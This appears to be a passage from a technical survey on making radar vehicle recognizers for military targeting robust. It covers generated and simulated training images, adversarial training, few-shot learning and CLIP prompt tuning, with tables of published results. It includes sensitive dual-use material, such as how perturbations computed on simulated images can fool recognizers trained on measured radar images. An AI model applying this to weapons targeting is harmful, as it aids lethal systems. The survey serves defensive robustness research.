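| Generated images | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
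|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% → 92.3% | 63.4% → 64.1% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| 20 million | Vision transformer | 92.2% → 93.3% | 66.4% → 67.7% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |

The gain was largest without generated images, although another method that doesn't use a diffusion model reached 57.2 percent in that setting. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so its features must have captured something in those photographs that adversarial training did not pick up. Noise alone doesn't explain the gain, because when Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy images, robust accuracy with one million generated images fell to 62.6 percent, below the result without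 matching.

Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality is not the main reason generated images help. Training on generated images concentrated the classifier's information in fewer independent features, while matching spread it across more, so the two methods seem to work differently. A vehicle laboratory could try matching when its generated images are too poor to train on, but a generator that has memorized its training set may not have useful features either.

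### What a generator learns from 20 or 200 images

The mathematics of diffusion shows why a small training set leads to copies. Given a noisy image $x_t$ and training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the estimate of the original with the lowest training error is a weighted average of the training images, with weights

$$w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right).$$

As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, so a generator that fitted its training set perfectly would only reproduce it. Real networks produce new images because they fit imperfectly and blend similar examples. With 20 images there is little to blend, and even a small network may be able to store them all. Adversarial training on the copies would then risk the same memorization as training on the originals.

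Missing viewing angles are a further problem. With 5 images taken from random directions around a vehicle, the largest gap between neighboring views averages 164 degrees. This average falls to 65 degrees with 20 images and 11 degrees with 200. Radar reflections can change within a degree or two, so a generator's output inside a wide gap is a guess. Some generators take the viewing direction as an input, but that doesn't supply the missing measurements.

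The guesses may also violate the physics of radar. Two metal plates that meet at a right angle can look bright from one direction and almost vanish from another, and the length of a shadow depends on the vehicle's height and the radar's angle. A diffusion model learns these relations only as patterns among pixels, so it could combine a turret reflection from one view with a shadow from another. Adversarial training would then make the recognizer rely on a combination that no real tank produces. FID may miss such errors because its features come from photographs. Images computed from a 3D model avoid this problem but have other errors.

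With 200 images spread across viewing angles, a generator might fill in the missing views of one vehicle. If all 200 show the same T-72, they provide no evidence of how other T-72s differ.

### Standard accuracy on MSTAR

In *Diffusion-augmented direct classification*, Ying, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained generators on 5 or 10 MSTAR images per class. They then generated 500 images per class and trained a classifier that compares each new image with the few real ones. The table shows standard accuracy with the same classifier throughout.

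| Generator | FID | 5 real images per class | 10 real images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random shifts and rotations) | – | 38.8% | 66.4% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 22.4 | 64.6% | 81.3% |
| DiT-S/2, a diffusion transformer | 19.6 | 61.1% | 82.4% |
| Small diffusion model by Ying and colleagues | 9.5 | 73.3% | 85.7% |

These gains are large, but the baseline may be weak because rotating a radar image also rotates the shadow, which in reality always points away from the radar. Other methods designed for small training sets did about as well as the diffusion model, reaching up to 74.5 percent at 5 images per class and 84.6 percent at 10.

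Each generated image was also less useful than a real one. With a generator trained on 10 real images per class, the classifier needed about 250 generated images in total to beat the 66.4 percent accuracy it reached when trained on the 100 real images with shifts and rotations. Accuracy leveled off at around 1,000 generated images, or 100 per class.

The training image counts match the version of MSTAR with one vehicle per class, but the test counts match the version with variants. Nearly a quarter of the test images therefore appear to show a T-72 or BMP-2 that the generator was not trained on. Separate accuracies for these images would show whether the gain extends to unfamiliar vehicles, but the published accuracies combine them with images of familiar ones.

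These gains are all in standard accuracy. Ying and colleagues also tested their classifier with random speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar, and its accuracy held up well except at the strongest noise level. But random noise is much easier to resist than an attack, and they did not train adversarially or run PGD. It is therefore unknown whether images from such a small generator would raise robust accuracy on vehicles. The CIFAR-10 results are encouraging, but those generators had 500 to 1,000 times as many images per class.

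### Checks before using generated images

The first check is whether the generator is copying its training images. A laboratory with 230 views of one T-72 can train the generator on every second view, hold out the rest, then generate 115 new images and find the nearest real view to each. If the generator has learned how the tank looks between training views, about half of the new images should be closest to a held-out view. If 95 of the 115 are closest to a training view, it is mostly copying. The comparison should ignore small shifts, since a copy moved by three pixels can differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel. Plotting the matched views by direction also shows which sides of the vehicle the generator rarely produces.

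The next check uses vehicles that neither the generator nor the classifier has seen. In the version of MSTAR with variants, the laboratory could leave out one T-72 and one BMP-2, train the classifier with and without generated images, and attack both resulting networks on images of the missing vehicles. If robust accuracy rises only on familiar vehicles, the network is learning more about those particular vehicles from the generated images. Leaving the two vehicles out of the classifier's training data alone would invalidate the test, because the generated images could still contain information about them.

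The two networks should also get the same number of updates and attack steps. On MSTAR's 2,747 images, 200 epochs with batches of 128 make about 4,300 updates, so the network trained with generated images should get no more than that. Each network should keep its best validation checkpoint. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wang and colleagues, a million generated images added 18 points at the end of training but only 9 at the best checkpoint, so early stopping alone could have provided half of the apparent gain. Longer runs should be compared separately, because they helped with generated images and hurt without them.

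To test whether the diffusion model is worth using, the laboratory can train a third network on the blurry Gaussian samples described earlier. Each sample is the average image of a class plus random amounts of each training image's difference from that average, and the samples take minutes to make. If the diffusion images give no higher robust accuracy on the unseen vehicles than these samples do, the laboratory can drop the diffusion model and record another vehicle instead.

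## Training on simulated images and testing on measured ones

A radar simulator can make thousands of images of a tank from just a 3D model, whereas a generative model needs existing images of the tank first. Networks trained entirely on simulated images, using adversarial training among other techniques, now correctly classify 87 to 88 percent of measured MSTAR test images.

That figure is a standard accuracy. Radar experiments suggest that adversarial training on simulated images can raise standard accuracy on measured images, but nobody appears to have tested whether it also makes the network robust to attacks on measured images.

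### From a 3D model to a radar image

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) use Salsa, a simulator from the French company Scalian DS, in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*. Salsa starts from a 3D model of a vehicle whose surface is a mesh of small flat facets. The user assigns each facet a material, then sets the viewing direction and the radar's resolution and noise level. Salsa sends a dense bundle of rays toward the vehicle and follows each one as it bounces from facet to facet, as if off mirrors. At the last facet, it uses the material and the polarization to calculate how strong a wave returns to the radar.

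Suppose ray $k$ returns with strength $a_k$ after a round trip of length $2R_k$ and lands at position $p_k$ in the image. The simulated signal at position $p$ is

$$s(p)=\sum_k a_k\,e^{-4\pi iR_k/\lambda}\,h(p-p_k)+\text{noise},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $h$ is the blur that the radar adds to every point. The brightness of the pixel depends on the size of $s(p)$. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves that arrive out of step cancel. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, moving one of two neighboring reflectors 0.75 centimeters farther from the radar turns full reinforcement into cancellation, so small errors in a 3D model can change the image a lot.

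MOCEM, an older simulator that Scalian DS develops for the French defense ministry, instead searches the 3D model for the shapes that dominate radar images, such as flat plates and corners formed by two or three plates. It calculates each shape's echo with a formula.

In 2022, MOCEM took two weeks on two personal computers to simulate 21,600 images, which covered ten vehicles at three depression angles and every half degree around each vehicle. Salsa now produces the same number in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

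### Where simulated images depart from measured ones

The 3D model rarely matches the vehicle that the radar recorded. For their 2022 experiments, Camus and colleagues downloaded one ready-made model per MSTAR class and compared it with photographs and manuals. The model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimeters too long and had no front winch. The model of the D7 bulldozer had its blade raised, but the real blade rested on the ground. The team had also mistakenly given the log tied to the back of the ZSU-23-4 antiaircraft gun the reflectivity of metal.

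The ground matters too, because radar waves bounce between it and the vehicle. In 2026, Camus and colleagues simulated the same vehicles on different surfaces, trained networks on each set and tested them on measured MSTAR images.

| Ground in the simulation | Standard accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Nine rough surfaces, one at a time | 82.3% to 86.4% |
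| All nine rough surfaces mixed | 86.5% |

A perfectly flat surface makes the bounces too regular and too strongly directional. A mixture of surfaces did as well as the best single surface, so a laboratory doesn't have to know what ground its targets will stand on. Ground moisture made little difference.

The empty ground around the vehicle also looks different in simulated images. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that SAMPLE's simulated backgrounds come from a uniform rough surface and differ from the measured ones in average brightness and graininess.

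Both French simulators also save time by calculating echoes from a single antenna position, the middle of the flight path. A real radar combines hundreds or thousands of pulses as it flies past, so parts of the vehicle can move gradually into shadow during the recording, an effect the single-position calculation omits.

### Why the closely matched SAMPLE images misled

In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on its measured ones. An ordinary ResNet18 reached 64 percent standard accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 77 percent. Combining softened labels, added noise and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) raised it to 91 percent. Averaging several networks brought the best combinations to almost 95 percent. These results suggested that simulated images could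 nearly make up for the shortage of measured ones.

In 2022, Camus and colleagues tried the same methods, training on MOCEM images of the downloaded 3D models and testing on MSTAR. Each entry in the last two columns is the average of 50 training runs.

| Training method | SAMPLE | Downloaded models | Downloaded models, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
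| Softened labels | 77.5% | 24.0% | 44.4% |
| Mixup | 80.1% | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Softened labels, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5% | 21.9% | 36.9% |

With the downloaded models, the recipe that had reached 91 percent accuracy on SAMPLE fell to 20 percent (guessing among ten classes gives about 10 percent). Adversarial training did best, although it had been unremarkable on SAMPLE. Noise and dropout, which had helped most on SAMPLE, now lowered accuracy. Every method converged well on the simulated images, so a laboratory that validated only on those images would have chosen the wrong recipe.

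SAMPLE was easier for two main reasons. Its makers used notes and photographs from the original collection to match the 3D models to the measured vehicles, down to their equipment. They also shifted each measured image until the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the matching simulated image. Nobody can do this for an unknown vehicle in the field, because choosing the matching simulated image requires knowing the vehicle's class.

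To check this explanation, Camus and colleagues made SAMPLE's test less favorable by restoring the original positions of the measured vehicles and adding images of other T-72s and BMP-2s. The best accuracy fell from 91 to 49 percent. Randomly shifting the training images by up to five pixels, together with adversarial training, noise and dropout, raised it to 66 percent. Even in this version, three quarters of the simulated images showed models that matched the measured vehicles.

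Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest how simulated and measured images in SAMPLE still differ once the vehicles match. Their method fits three bell curves to the brightness values in each simulated image. The two darker curves mostly describe ground and shadow, and the brightest mostly describes the vehicle. The method then changes the averages of the darker curves by up to 60 percent and their spreads by up to 40 percent, leaves the brightest curve unchanged, and adds noise.

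Without any adversarial training, this raised a ResNet18's accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images from 52 to 95 percent. Noise alone gave 62 percent, and changing the brightness curves alone gave 90. So most of the remaining gap in SAMPLE seems to lie in the background and the faint parts of the vehicle. A 3D model with the wrong turret or fuel barrel poses a further problem, which this experiment didn't test.

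### Combining randomization with adversarial training

Kim and colleagues' method is a form of domain randomization, which varies everything the laboratory can't know in advance so that a measured image looks like one more variation. In 2022, Camus and colleagues gave every simulated image a new background brightness, noise level, resolution and position in each epoch. The background brightness ranged over 15 decibels, a factor of about 32 in power. They also erased half of the vehicle's brightest points at random, which imitates missing equipment or a slightly different shape.

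They combined this with adversarial training using the single-step fast gradient sign method, and limited the overall size of each alteration instead of the change in each pixel. This worked better for them than the 50-step PGD that Inkawhich and colleagues had used. The table adds one part of the recipe at a time.

| Recipe | Standard accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 alone | 23.5% |
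| Adding random shifts | 43.1% |
| Adding the other randomization | 50.5% |
| Adding adversarial training | 66.7% |
| Switching to a larger network, DenseNet121 | 73.4% |
| Averaging ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3% |

The first two rows are for a simulated background about as bright as MSTAR's, and a laboratory would have to guess that brightness. With the least suitable background that Camus and colleagues tried, the figures in those rows were 19.3 and 25.5 percent, and the other randomization added 25 points instead of 7.

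Adversarial training contributed more as the rest of the training setup improved. It added about 4 points to the plain network, 11 after random shifts and 16 after full randomization, though the last figure comes from the single-step attack and the others from PGD. Adversarial training may help because it discourages a network from relying on faint details, which are probably where simulated and measured images differ most. It can't correct for a vehicle that sits five pixels from its position in every training image.

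Training on more simulated views also raised accuracy. In a smaller test with five classes and SAMPLE's range of angles, the network's accuracy rose from 64.1 percent with 386 simulated training images to 78.8 percent with 2,215.

Experiments on photographs suggest that adversarial training does not always help when the test images look different from the training images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind not included in training. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on that kind in all four image sets, from 80.2 to 75.3 percent in one and from 44.1 to 27.5 percent in another. The gain on radar images may depend on flaws peculiar to simulation. The evidence for that gain also comes largely from one team, so another laboratory should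 check it with its own simulator.

### Comparing simulated with measured training images

Networks trained on MSTAR's measured images reach 95 to 99 percent accuracy, but they get help from vehicles and grass they saw in training. A network trained only on simulated images gets no such help, so its accuracy of 75 percent is not directly comparable.

Camus and colleagues also trained networks on measured images of one T-72 and tested them on the others. Average accuracy on T-72 images was 93.4 percent for the tank used in training and 71.6 percent for the others. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80.5 and 67.7 percent. The network trained on simulated images scored 77.2 percent on T-72s and 80.2 percent on BMP-2s, although the 3D models used in the simulation matched none of the vehicles exactly.

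This suggests that if a laboratory has measured images of only one tank, a good simulation could work as well as those images for recognizing a tank that looks a little different. It doesn't show that simulated images are better than measured ones, because the two networks used different designs and training methods, and only two classes have variants.

### More accurate simulation in 2025 and 2026

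*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares the simulators MOCEM and Salsa using the same 3D models, materials and training method. Standard accuracy on MSTAR was 80.6 percent after training on MOCEM images, 86.4 percent on Salsa images and 87.9 percent on both. The two simulators simplify the physics in different ways, so training on both probably makes it harder for the network to rely on the errors of either one.

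The remaining mistakes vary by vehicle. The network trained on both sets classified 99 percent of D7 bulldozer images correctly but only 76 percent of T-72 images, and it mistook 20 percent of the T-72 images for T-62s. If the two tanks are treated as one class, "main battle tank", overall accuracy rises to 92.1 percent. A laboratory that has to tell them apart should look at the accuracy for each tank instead of the average.

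By 2026, Salsa alone reached 87 percent accuracy when the training images mixed different ground surfaces and five networks voted. Simulating the vehicle with rays that each covered a square 1 millimeter wide gave about the same accuracy as using 1-centimeter squares. Accuracy fell to 79.5 percent with 10-centimeter squares and to 41.6 percent with squares about 32 centimeters wide.

The later experiments don't include a network trained without adversarial training, so it is unknown how much adversarial training contributes at 87 percent accuracy. The team has tested its methods on the same MSTAR images since 2022, and in 2026 it used accuracy on those images to help choose the ray spacing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choices that happen to suit MSTAR.

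A separate test reduces this concern. Camus and colleagues report similar results on measured images from another radar, with different vehicles and viewing angles. The people who made the simulated images and trained the networks never saw the test images.

### Searching for difficult conditions

Domain randomization draws the background and sensor settings at random. A laboratory can instead search during training for the settings that raise the loss most. Write $v$ for a 3D model of class $y$, $\phi$ for the physical settings and $G(v,\phi)$ for the simulated image. The goal becomes

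$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(v,y)}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}L\big(\theta,G(v,\phi),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the range of settings that the laboratory considers realistic. Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024), in *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, explored background and sensor settings this way and tested the resulting networks on measured images.

The search is now limited by a range in physical units, such as a background between −20 and −5 decibels, instead of a pixel budget. But it may keep choosing the brightest background, which hides the vehicle much as a directed attack does and could backfire in the same way. A laboratory should compare the search with random draws from the same range before adopting it.

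A simulator can also vary the vehicle. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* randomly moves the corners of a 3D model's facets to measure how errors in the model affect recognition. It uses SLICY, a test object made of simple reflectors, which makes the effects easier to interpret. MOCEM lists every reflector before drawing the image, so a program can move or delete some of them. Delhommé and colleagues trained on MOCEM images with variations of this kind and reached almost 71 percent on MSTAR, according to Camus and colleagues.

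Camus and colleagues plan to rotate turrets and add or remove fuel tanks in their next experiments with Salsa. MSTAR has almost none of this variation, and recording it with a real radar would take another flight for every arrangement.

### Whether robust accuracy carries over

No published study appears to have trained a network adversarially on simulated images and then tested it against attacks on measured ones. In 2022, Camus and colleagues used adversarial training to raise standard accuracy and evaluated only that.

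Camus and colleagues came closest in their 2026 experiments. They attacked simulated test images with new ground surfaces, and their networks classified 93.6 percent of them correctly. The attack was meant to imitate the difference between simulated and measured images. But networks trained the same way scored only 87 percent on unattacked measured images, so the real difference lowered accuracy more than the attack did. The networks' robust accuracy on measured images can't be higher than 87 percent and could be far lower.

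Results on photographs give some indication of how far. Alhamoud and colleagues measured standard and robust accuracy on familiar and unseen kinds of images, using AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, for networks trained on a mix of unaltered and PGD-altered images.

| Image set | Familiar kinds | Unseen kind | Robust as a share of standard |
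|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8%, 76.0% | 75.3%, 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0%, 52.3% | 52.2%, 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS | 79.7%, 58.8% | 69.2%, 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6%, 52.9% | 27.5%, 4.0% | 74% → 14% |

The last column separates the loss of robustness from the loss of standard accuracy. On the first three sets, robust accuracy fell mostly because standard accuracy fell, and the network still resisted attacks on most of the images it could classify. On TerraIncognita, robustness nearly disappeared. That set contains photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras, and the test images come from a camera location not included in the training data. Moving a vehicle recognizer to a new site is a similar change.

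A radar network with 87 percent standard accuracy on measured images would have a robust accuracy of about 57 to 65 percent if it behaved like the first three sets, but about 12 percent if it behaved like TerraIncognita. This range is too wide for planning, and the perturbation budget is only a quarter of the usual 8/255.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models on changed images and also found severe losses of robustness. Models that were more robust on familiar images were usually more robust on the changed ones too. Higher robust accuracy on simulated images is therefore probably a good sign for measured ones, but only a test on measured images can show how much of that accuracy remains.

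### Perturbations computed on simulated images

An opponent with 3D models of its own vehicles can also simulate images of them. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measures how often alterations computed only from simulated images fool networks trained on measured ones. Its results are averages over eleven networks at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

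| Alteration | Share of measured images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Random noise | under 0.2% |
| PGD, computed from simulated images | 25% |
| PGD, computed from measured images | 52% |
| Strengthened PGD, computed from simulated images | 46% to 53% |

Simulated images gave about half the success rate of measured ones (first three rows), and stronger methods closed most of that gap (last row). In a smaller test that added a few simulated reflectors instead of changing every pixel, the success rate was 26 to 35 percent. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) reports higher success than earlier methods under the same restrictions, so the 2024 rates are not an upper limit.

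Keeping the network and its training images secret therefore gives only partial protection. The size of the risk in practice is less certain. Peng and colleagues used twice the usual budget, which raises the rates, but they tested the networks on the images used to train them, which are probably harder to attack than new ones. None of the eleven networks was trained adversarially, so the rates could be much lower for a robust network.

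The results also give some hope that robustness carries over from simulated to measured images. If the same alterations fool networks trained on either kind of image, the networks share some weaknesses, so adversarial training on simulated images might make a network less vulnerable on measured ones.

But standard accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how many weaknesses simulation-trained and measured-trained networks share. Adding noise during training raised a simulation-trained network's standard accuracy on measured images from 66 to 91 percent, but alterations computed from that network then fooled measured-trained networks 18 percent of the time, down from 25. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a network with good standard accuracy on measured images also has good robust accuracy on them.

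### A test for both questions

The laboratory should start with 3D models that it has not adjusted to match the test vehicles, such as ready-made models with generic materials. Two models per class are better than one, because the second can supply simulated validation images that show a different vehicle from the training images. The laboratory should leave each measured vehicle where the detection stage places it in the cut-out, without aligning it to a matching simulated image.

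The laboratory must reserve some measured images for testing. In the version of MSTAR with variants, it could use one T-72 and one BMP-2 to choose the noise levels, the training budget and the stopping point, then test on the other twelve vehicles. Ideally, a separate team would hold the test images until the network is final, as in the French team's second test.

Four networks are enough to separate the effects of randomization and adversarial training: one trained with neither, one with only randomization, one with only adversarial training, and one with both. All four should use the same simulated images and the same number of updates. The laboratory should report each network's standard and robust accuracy on simulated validation images and on measured test images.

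The attack on measured images should use full knowledge of the network and target the complete recognizer. If the recognizer averages five networks over 20 shifted copies of each image, as the French recognizer does, the attack has to compute the gradient through all 100 predictions. Simulated and measured images also need the same brightness scale. Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic scale and SAMPLE uses a quarter-power scale, so a perturbation of 8/255 corresponds to a different change in echo strength in each.

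Suppose the network trained with both randomization and adversarial training scores 90 percent standard and 75 percent robust accuracy on simulated images, but 85 and 40 percent on measured ones. If the network trained with randomization alone scores 80 percent standard accuracy on measured images, adversarial training has added five points. But robust accuracy is 83 percent of standard accuracy on simulated images and only 47 percent on measured ones, so much of the robustness has not carried over. The first thing to try would be more variety in the simulated vehicles and grounds. If the measured figures were instead 60 and 50 percent, robustness would have carried over well, and the laboratory should look for how its unaltered simulated images differ from the measured ones.

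## Recognizing a class from one to twenty images

A laboratory may have hundreds of images of common trucks but only five of a new missile launcher. Few-shot learning recognizes such a class by reusing what a network has learned from other classes. Its standard accuracy can be good, but its robust accuracy is much lower. In early tests on photographs, with one image per class and an attack budget of 8/255, the most robust network correctly classified 21 to 32 percent of attacked images, compared with 20 percent for always giving the same answer.

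### One training episode

The few labeled images of the new classes are called support images, and the images to classify are called query images. A 5-shot task has five support images per class, and most tests use five classes at a time. The network first learns from base classes, which are other classes with many labeled images.

Meta-learning turns the base classes into thousands of small practice tasks, called episodes. Suppose the base classes are forty types of civilian vehicle. For one episode, the computer picks five types, perhaps a bus, a van, a pickup, a crane and a fuel truck, and draws 5 support images and 15 query images of each. In a simple method called ProtoNet, a feature extractor $f_\theta$ turns every image into a list of numbers. The average over the $K$ support images of class $k$ is that class's prototype:

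$$c_k=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}f_\theta(x_i).$$

ProtoNet assigns each query image to the class with the nearest prototype. Suppose each image is represented by two features, with the fuel truck's prototype at (2, 4) and the bus's at (6, 2). A query image of a fuel truck at (3, 3) has a squared distance of 2 from the truck prototype and 10 from the bus prototype, so ProtoNet correctly labels it "fuel truck". If an attacker alters the pixels so that the features move to (5, 3), the distances swap and the label becomes "bus".

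At the end of the episode, the trainer adjusts $\theta$ to bring the 75 query images closer to their own prototypes. The next episode uses five other types, so the network has to learn features that separate vehicles in general. After training, the laboratory freezes the feature extractor and averages the features of its five launcher images, which lets it recognize launchers without further training.

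Other methods fit a small linear classifier to the support features instead of averaging them. R2-D2 uses ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and MetaOptNet uses a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin.

### Adversarial querying

None of these methods is robust by itself. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, attacked all three with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and robust accuracy was near zero. Adversarial training on the support images barely helped. With MAML, which updates the whole network for each new task, it raised robust accuracy from 0.03 to 1.55 percent on 5-shot tasks from Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Five images per class are too few to make a fragile network robust, so the robustness has to come from the base classes.

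Their method, adversarial querying, changes the training episode as follows:

1. Draw support and query images from a few base classes.
2. Fit the classifier to the unaltered support images.
3. Alter the query images, within the budget, to raise the loss of that classifier.
4. Adjust the feature extractor to lower the loss on the altered query images, taking into account how the change would have affected the fit in step 2.

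With $S$ for the support images and $A(\theta,S)$ for the parameters after fitting, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(A(\theta,S),\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial querying attacks only the query images because they represent the images that the recognizer will process in use. Attacking the support images as well would double the number of attacks, which already take up most of the training time. It can also make the network depend on support images being attacked in later use. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, a MAML network trained with both kinds of attack had 77.7 percent robust accuracy when fitted to five unaltered images per class, compared with 95.9 percent for adversarial querying. Attacking both did slightly better on 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, with 19.1 against 17.9 percent, but both figures are lower than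 the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

### Robust pretraining with a new classifier

A laboratory could instead train one network adversarially on all the base classes without episodes, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer to the support images. Goldblum and colleagues compared this method with adversarial querying, using the same networks and classifiers. The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, for R2-D2. CIFAR-FS is a set of small photographs from CIFAR-100.

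| Photographs and images per class | Ordinary meta-learning | Robust pretraining, new classifier | Adversarial querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | 68.4%, 0% | 38.2%, 26.8% | 52.4%, 32.3% |
| CIFAR-FS, 5 | 82.8%, 0% | 53.3%, 33.3% | 69.3%, 44.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | 55.2%, 0% | 27.9%, 17.7% | 37.9%, 20.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | 73.0%, 0% | 39.1%, 25.3% | 57.9%, 31.5% |

Adversarial querying did best in every row, perhaps because ordinary robust pretraining only trains a network to tell the base classes apart. Its advantage in robust accuracy was smaller with one image per class, and for ProtoNet it disappeared, with 26.5 against 26.3 percent on CIFAR-FS and 17.7 against 18.1 percent on Mini-ImageNet.

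More images helped about as much as a better method. Going from one image per class to five raised the robust accuracy of adversarial querying by 11 or 12 points. For a rare launcher, four more images may therefore help as much as a more complicated training procedure.

Whichever route a laboratory takes, it should keep the feature extractor fixed when it adds the new class. In a 5-shot test of MAML, updating only the last layer instead of every layer raised robust accuracy from 23.1 to 25.2 percent and standard accuracy from 33.5 to 40.1 percent.

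These scores are precise because they are averages over many random tasks, with 150,000 test images in all. But a laboratory has only one set of support images, and its result could be much better or worse than the average. The tasks were easier than real target recognition in one respect, because they contained only five classes, all of them new. A fielded recognizer has to distinguish the launcher from every vehicle it was already trained to recognize, including trucks with hundreds of training images.

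### Tuning the prompt of a vision-language model

Recent work starts from much larger pretrained models. CLIP, a vision-language model, learned from about 400 million images with captions to give an image and its caption similar features. To classify an image, it compares the image's features $z(x)$ with the features $t_c$ of a sentence about each class, such as "a photo of a tank":

$$p(c\mid x)\propto\exp\!\big(\cos(z(x),t_c)/\tau\big),$$

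where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly it favors the best match. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with lists of numbers learned from the support images and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. With so few numbers to learn, a handful of images can be enough. Adversarial prompt tuning learns them from attacked images.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found a new form of overfitting in this method. As tuning continued, the loss on attacked images stayed steady for the training classes but rose for other classes. They attribute this to shortcuts, which are features that help against attacks on the training classes but are uninformative for others.

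Their remedy, ADAPT, trains a decoy prompt alongside the real one. The decoy learns to classify the attacked images while moving away from the meaning of the ordinary sentence, so it tends to learn the shortcuts. The real prompt learns from the same attacked images, but one penalty keeps it close to the ordinary sentence and another pushes it away from the decoy's direction. The decoy is needed only during training.

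The table covers a version of ADAPT that also adds learned inputs to the image side of the model. The results are averages over eleven sets of photographs, at a budget of 4/255.

| Images per class | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no tuning) | 33.7% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 38.1% | 13.5% |
| 4 | about 45% | about 17% |
| 16 | 51–53% | about 21% |

The robust accuracies for 4 and 16 images are calculated from the harmonic means of the two accuracies that Chen and colleagues report. Robust accuracy rose by less than three percentage points with the first image and was only about 21 percent with sixteen, even though the perturbation budget was half the usual 8/255. These scores aren't comparable with those from five-class tasks, because most of the eleven datasets have around a hundred classes or more, and guessing among a hundred classes would score about 1 percent.

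*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a budget of only 1/255. Its method keeps nine altered copies of each training image. After each gradient step, it saves the three with the highest loss and makes six new ones by adding small random changes or blending pairs. The prompt therefore trains against more varied attacks than PGD alone produces.

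Standard accuracy was 36.8 percent with one image per class, 58.2 percent with four and 66.6 percent with sixteen. CLIP without tuning scored 61.9 percent on the same sets, so adversarial tuning lowered accuracy by 25 points with one image per class and by 3.7 points with four. The networks of Chen and colleagues probably avoided such a drop because they started from a version of CLIP that was already adversarially trained.

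Jia and colleagues report 40.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with sixteen images per class, but this figure may be too high. AutoAttack is supposed to be stronger than PGD, yet on a set of texture photographs their network scored higher under AutoAttack (33.4 percent) than under PGD (32.0 percent).

The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the tuning method. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the best tuning method raised an adversarially trained CLIP model's robust accuracy on unseen classes from about 16 percent to about 18. A larger adversarially trained model went from 40 percent to 41. A laboratory with a handful of images should therefore look for a better robust model before tuning prompts. The larger model may be too big for a drone, but a smaller one could still be distilled from it.

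### Comparing distributions instead of points

A prototype made from one or five images can easily lie in the wrong place. Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, represent each class by a Gaussian distribution of features, with an average and a spread, and compare distributions using the Hellinger distance. For a single feature with averages $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and spreads $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, its square is

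$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

If both spreads are 1, averages 2 apart give $H^2=0.39$, averages 6 apart give 0.99, and averages 20 apart give almost exactly 1. $H^2$ never exceeds 1, which Lee and colleagues say keeps training stable when a few support images are unusual.

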